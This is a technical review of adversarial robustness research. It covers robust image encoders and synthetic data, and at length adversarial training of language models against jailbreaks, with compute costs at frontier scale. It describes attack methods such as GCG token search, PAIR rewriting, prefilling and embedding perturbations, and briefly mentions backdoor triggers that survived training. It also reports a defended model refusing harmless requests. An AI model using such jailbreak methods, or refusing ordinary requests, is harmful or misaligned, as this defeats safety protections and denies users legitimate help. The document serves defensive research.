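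The comparison overstates the benefit of adversarial pretraining because ΔCLIP also has about twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned encoders, takes larger images as input, and was trained on different data with better captions. Training data alone can make a large difference. An ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M scores 89.6% on clean Stanford Cars images, 12 points above OpenAI's encoder of the same size. A fair test would fine-tune an ordinary ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B, but Wang, Xie and colleagues don't report one. Still, these differences probably don't fully explain the gap of more than 30 points.

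### Robust encoders in models that write text

The same pattern appears when LLaVA, the language model described earlier, uses the encoder to process images. Wang, Xie and colleagues scored LLaVA's captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people. On clean images, LLaVA scored 121.7 with the original CLIP and 120.1 with ΔCLIP. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 4.4 with the original CLIP, 52.8 with FARE and 100.1 with ΔCLIP.

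Training LLaVA itself on attacked images, starting from ΔCLIP, took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 graphics cards, or 1,150 GPU-hours. It raised accuracy on a question-answering test from 41.1% to 52.4% at an attack radius of 8/255. The same training starting from the ordinary CLIP encoder produced a model that didn't work at all.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) also found, independently, that adversarial training made LLaVA worse on both clean and attacked images when it started from an ordinary encoder, but helped when it started from an AdvXL encoder. Even without adversarial training of LLaVA itself, building the model around AdvXL encoders improved captioning under strong attacks by an average of 28 CIDEr points and question answering by 11.7 points, compared with swapping in an encoder that others had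 made robust by fine-tuning.

Malik and colleagues conclude that captions during adversarial pretraining matter more than scale alone. To test this, they fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and measured zero-shot robustness. AdvXL's encoders did well and encoders trained only on ImageNet did poorly, but the ImageNet encoders had also seen about a thousandth as many different images. Separating the effect of captions from that of scale would require an encoder trained adversarially on a billion images without captions.

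### Synthetic images on ImageNet

Generated images are another way to get more data, and the best CIFAR-10 networks had already used them. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied them to ImageNet and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, which appears to be the highest ImageNet score as of late 2026. They credit the result to more synthetic data and larger networks. They also found that the training loss began to oscillate, which led to overfitting, and adjusted the training to limit this.

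The lead over AdvXL's ViT-g is about half a point. AdvXL's score comes from the usual 5,000 test images, so the gap amounts to 27 images and the two methods are practically equal. Web images and synthetic images seem to be alternative ways to reach the same robustness, and ViT-g provides the best estimate of the compute needed to score above 70%.

Smaller networks also gain from synthetic images but reach much lower accuracy. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, started from DINOv3, a public set of networks pretrained without labels, and generated four million images. They also trained the classifier so that its features for an attacked image resembled the image generator's internal features for a slightly noisy copy of the same image.

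| Training | ConvNeXt-B clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | ViT-B clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 71.9% | 49.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| With synthetic images | 74.4% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| With synthetic images and feature matching | 76.3% | 56.4% | 76.9% | 55.5% |

The synthetic images added three to five points of robustness, and feature matching added up to two more. The best score is almost the same as the 56.2% and 56.3% that networks of this size had reached by 2023 after training for 250 to 300 epochs without synthetic images. Going well beyond 56% seems to require a larger network as well as more data.

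*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that some synthetic training images closely resemble test images, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most. Training on the most similar 1% of synthetic images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. All such gains in robustness scores may therefore overstate how well these networks handle truly new images. Choosing the most similar 1% requires the test set, so the finding doesn't offer a way to save 99% of the computation.

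### Who can afford these runs

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a Google TPU v4-512, a cluster of special-purpose processors with 512 cores on 256 chips. This amounts to about 43,000 chip-hours. The largest of the early ImageNet runs on GPU clusters took 12,000 GPU-hours on much slower hardware. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, one ΔCLIP run would cost about $130,000, not counting failed attempts and smaller experiments.

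If ViT-g ran equally efficiently, training it would take around 23,000 chip-hours, or $70,000. Using the same images at 224 pixels with three attack steps would raise the cost to nearly $600,000. These estimates depend heavily on efficiency, because ΔCLIP's operations add up to only about an eighth of what the chips could do in a week at full speed.

These sums are small for a large technology company, but most university groups can't pay them without help. The AdvXL team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, received a gift from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and computing from Google and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. ΔCLIP was joint work with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US. A group with one or two graphics cards is limited to short fine-tuning runs like FARE's, which take a few hours for a small encoder.

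Researchers can also skip adversarial pretraining by starting from a robust network that another group has trained. UCSC-VLAA's code page for *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) offers AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g weights for download under a licence that allows commercial use. Malik and colleagues built their robust versions of LLaVA on these encoders without doing the pretraining themselves.

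## Adversarial training of large language models (2023 to 2026)

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An image attack can change every pixel value slightly, but an attack on text has to replace or add whole tokens. Strong attacks on text therefore take much more computation, and most research on training against them has been on finding a substitute that takes less.

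Much of this work defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually evaluate these defenses by attack success rate, where lower is better.

### Why text needs a search

PGD works because the gradient predicts the loss well over very short distances. Tokens are much farther apart, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing one with another, and the attack has to run the model on many candidates. It can't try every combination, because a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions.

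Most of these studies use a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 513 forward passes and one backward pass for each GCG step, compared with one of each for a PGD step. A complete GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a lighter version for testing, which still takes 500 steps with 64 candidates each, or 32,000 forward passes per prompt.

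Nearly all the computation in a GCG step goes into testing candidates. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), each step tests 128 candidates, and changing the computation assumed for the backward pass by a factor of two changes the total by about 1% for large models.

### A pool of searched attacks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, report that GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, using an A100 graphics card. To make training possible, they borrowed from free adversarial training the idea of carrying attacks over from one batch to the next. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), works as follows:

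1. Set up a pool of 180 attacks, each paired with the harmful reply it is meant to produce.
2. For each update, draw eight attacks from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful replies less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, to keep the model useful.
4. Every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool.

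On average, an attack is selected about once every 22 updates and lasts 250 updates before a reset, so it gets roughly 55 GCG steps. The 500-update run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Producing eight complete attacks for every update would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta with ordinary safety training. Robustness improved less against attacks that work differently from GCG. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable model without adversarial training scored 6.5.

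### Gradient attacks on embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so Xhonneux and colleagues attacked them with ten gradient steps. If $E(x)$ is the embedded prompt and $\hat y$ the harmful reply, each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

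with a limit on the size of the perturbation at each token. The result usually matches no real text, so an attacker who can only type prompts couldn't use it. The method depends on robustness to these artificial attacks carrying over to real ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues tried two training losses. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) has the same three aims as R2D2. Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) drops the ordinary conversations and instead compares the model's preference for the refusal with that of the original model. Both use LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to a frozen model.

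The table compares versions of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. PAIR is an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. The attack figures come from 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
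| Ordinary Zephyr | 75% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Trained on embedding attacks | 5% | 10% | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

R2D2 suffered a serious loss of usefulness that its knowledge score does not reflect. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please", apparently because the harmful training prompts were mostly commands. Standard MMLU testing misses these refusals because it leaves out the formatting that marks a conversation. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, and the Zephyr model trained on embedding attacks refused 217.

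Results on other models were uneven. CAT cut GCG's success rate against Mistral 7B from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, CAT left PAIR's success rate at 40% and reduced the share of harmless requests answered to 65%. CAPO stopped all the GCG and PAIR attacks on Phi-3-mini, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests.

The attacks during training were necessary. Training Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, on CAPO's loss without attacks lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points. The full method, with ten attack steps, lowered it by 52.5 points. A one-step version lowered it by 62.5 points, though scores on the general tests fell slightly more. This is promising because one step takes far less computation, but Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step version on one small model and only against GCG.

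They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The *p*-value of 0.0075 implies that they tested only about four models, so the correlation is weak evidence that embedding attacks can be used to predict robustness to text attacks.

### Attacks on hidden states

Latent adversarial training perturbs a language model's hidden states, as some earlier methods perturbed the hidden features of image classifiers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* without examples of the failures they wanted to prevent. They removed trojans (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and defended against types of attack left out of training.

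Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead chose perturbations to elicit specific harmful replies. They perturbed four layers at once, only at the prompt tokens, and combined this with embedding attacks. The table shows their results on Llama 3 8B. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts without attacking it, and a prefilling attack supplies the beginning of the model's reply.

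| Training | Relative compute | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 1 | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 9 | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The attacks multiplied the passes by nine and cost about 2.5 points on MMLU. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

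On Llama 2, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training, while the latent method again took nine times as many. The latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. The model trained with it answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 93.8% for the R2D2 model. Every run except R2D2 fit on one A100 or H100 GPU and finished in under 12 hours.

### How far pass counts exaggerate the saving

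Sheshadri and colleagues calculated that the latent method needs over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but they measured a difference of about 36 times in GPU-hours. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the size of the R2D2 run they assumed when counting passes.

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the attack search used by Mazeika and colleagues takes 165.6 million passes, assuming 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each. This is 299 times CAPO's total and 708 times CAT's. Sheshadri and colleagues count the same way. But Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight attacks each, which would take about 10.3 million passes, or 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's.

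The running times also support the smaller count. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 update on an A100. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU-hours, but Mazeika and colleagues report 128. For a whole training run, a saving of 20 to 50 times therefore seems more realistic than one of several hundred. A single attacked example still takes 2,570 passes with R2D2, compared with 20 for ten gradient steps.

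### Low-rank training and a pruned attacker

With the search gone, the gradient steps become the main expense. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, a paper from July 2026, researchers at Michigan State University estimate that eight attack steps take about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. For $k$ steps, $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens, their estimate of the total is

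$$2(k+3)NT + 2k\rho NT + 8NT$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of layers after the attacked one. The backward pass can stop at that layer, so attacking a later layer takes less work. For Llama 3.1 8B with $k$ = 8 and $\rho$ = 27/32, the total is $43.5NT$, of which the attack accounts for $29.5NT$.

One method reduces the computation needed for both the weight update and the attack. For the weight update, it freezes the model and trains a low-rank correction to the hidden states at one layer, which has at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. For the attack, it computes the perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of the model's weights. Earlier methods also transferred attacks from another network, but here that network is a reduced version of the model being trained.

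The researchers tested classifiers, not models that write replies. The table shows trillions of FLOPs per training example and the GCG attack's success on IMDB, a set of film reviews. All the networks kept clean accuracy of at least 94%.

| Training | Llama 8B, FLOPs | GCG success | Qwen 3B, FLOPs | GCG success | Pythia 1.4B, FLOPs | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97% | – | 99% | – | 97% |
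| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% | 331 | 35% | 162 | 19% |
| Embedding attacks, ten steps | 185 | 8% | 76 | 35% | 32 | 19% |
| Latent attacks, eight steps | 167 | 2% | 66 | 10% | 29 | 14% |
| Low-rank method, eight steps | 140 | 15% | 39 | 26% | 20 | 33% |

The low-rank method reduces computation by an average of 30% compared with latent training, but GCG attacks succeed more often against all three models trained with it. The memory reduction is larger. Peak memory for the Qwen model fell from 56.4 GB to 14.8 GB, which could let a training run fit on a smaller GPU.

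Embedding attacks appear to need more FLOPs than latent attacks because they were run with ten steps. With eight steps, the Llama figure would be about 154. This is lower than the figure for latent attacks because the embedding version trains only small added matrices. The low-rank figure for Llama matches the paper's formula with no neurons removed, so it may leave out the reduction from removing them. Including that reduction would give about 118.

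Removing neurons works only if the share removed is moderate and the neurons are chosen carefully. On Pythia, removing a quarter chosen this way raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%.

R2D2 requires only 5 to 22 times as much computation as latent training in this comparison. This version attacks 200 examples per round, tests 128 candidates per step and reuses the results in later training, but the search still takes over 97% of its computation. The extra computation was clearly worthwhile on one task, which required the model to compare two passwords in a very short prompt. GCG succeeded on this task 4% of the time after R2D2, 52% after the low-rank method and 88% after latent training. The attack added ten tokens, nearly the length of the prompt, which was probably too large a change for small hidden-state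 perturbations to imitate.

### How attack and defence compute grow

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by researchers at FAR.AI, Mila and the Université de Montréal, measures how the balance changes with model size. The researchers adversarially trained Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with 0.5 billion to 7 billion.

In each round, the researchers used GCG to attack 200 examples and added the attacked versions to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, taking up to 80% from the pool and favouring recent attacks with a high loss. They increased the search from 8 steps to 64 over the run because short attacks soon stopped working. They trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five to keep total computation similar.

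On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, usually with no loss of clean accuracy. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more FLOPs, because each pass required more computation. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On a spam-detection task, for example, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

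The attacker also benefits from more compute. If $\rho$ is now the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute per attack, a fit of the form

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

describes how success grows. When success is rare, doubling $\kappa$ multiplies it by about $2^a$. Adversarial training makes each level of success more expensive. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

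At every model size, doubling the compute spent on adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. Attacks on larger models needed more compute to begin with, so the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if both model size and adversarial training keep increasing.

These growth rates don't compare the two sides' total compute, because the developer trains the model once, while the attacker's figure covers an attack on a single input. The defence also used GCG, and the researchers note that latent attacks, which need less compute, might shift the balance towards the defender.

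### The bill at 10²⁶ operations

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A forum comment by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a later clarification that this figure includes post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A commenter replied that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

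Taking 10²⁶ as the budget, the finer count gives the following totals. The searched attack uses R2D2's five steps with 512 candidates.

| Share of tokens attacked | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps | Searched attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Last 1% | 1.007 × 10²⁶ | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | 9.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Last 0.01% | 1.00007 × 10²⁶ | 1.0007 × 10²⁶ | 1.09 × 10²⁶ |

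If a card does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, ordinary training would cost about $210 million. Attacks with ten gradient steps would add $1.4 billion if used throughout training, or $14 million if used only in the last 1%. The part of the run that includes attacks would take nearly eight times as long on the same hardware.

The 1% figure is an illustration. The added compute is proportional to the share of tokens attacked, so attacking 10% would add 67%. But the published experiments used far less than 1%. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with CAT takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations. If a frontier model needed a thousand times as many, that would be 0.001% of 10²⁶ operations.

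### Whether cost or coverage is the limit

The Michigan State researchers call adversarial training of modern language models "computationally infeasible". Xhonneux and colleagues claim more narrowly that searched attacks are arguably too expensive for training, especially on large datasets. The totals above support both claims for pretraining, where few developers would accept a cost 7.7 times as high. Cost also kept Xhonneux and colleagues from testing models with 70 billion parameters. A developer would have to repeat the training many times to find good settings.

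The compute required is a much weaker argument against adversarial training in post-training. Running gradient attacks on a small share of the data adds a few percent to total compute, and the safety data that needs them may be a small part of the post-training data. It is still unclear whether training on attacks that fit the compute budget also protects against unanticipated attacks.

Casper and colleagues say that adversarial training has struggled to fix failures unlike the attacks used in training. In a test by Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks, but PAIR attacks still succeeded 60% of the time. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, classifiers of every size that were trained on attacks at the end of a prompt gained little reliable protection against the same kind of attack at the beginning. Larger classifiers kept more of their robustness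 when the attack came near the end instead of at the very end, so scale helps when attacks differ slightly from those used in training.

Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak models by hand after latent adversarial training. They also cite an experiment in which adversarial training strengthened a hidden backdoor instead of removing it, because the attacks never found its trigger. Running more steps of the same attack wouldn't necessarily fix this.

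The range of attacks covered in training therefore seems more likely than compute to be the limit for post-training, although the experiments stop at about 12 billion parameters and nobody has shown that frontier models behave the same way. Compute still matters, because each additional kind of attack requires more of it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes one compromise, MixAT, which improves robustness by combining attacks found by search with gradient attacks on embeddings.

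### What developers disclose

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* calls adversarial training an industry standard and says that models usually go through it before public release. It gives no figures for any company. It also says that frontier developers probably use other defences, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs.

"Adversarial training" can also mean training on a fixed collection of attacks. This requires no attack steps during training, so it takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning and much less than the methods above. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that companies relied on people to find harmful prompts by hand, and that training on these prompts can improve robustness considerably. Xhonneux and colleagues treat training on a fixed set of generated attacks as data augmentation, because the attacks don't adapt as the model changes.

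Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. None of these headline measures isolates adversarial training. To estimate how much compute adversarial training uses, outsiders would need to know the number of attacked tokens and steps per attack.
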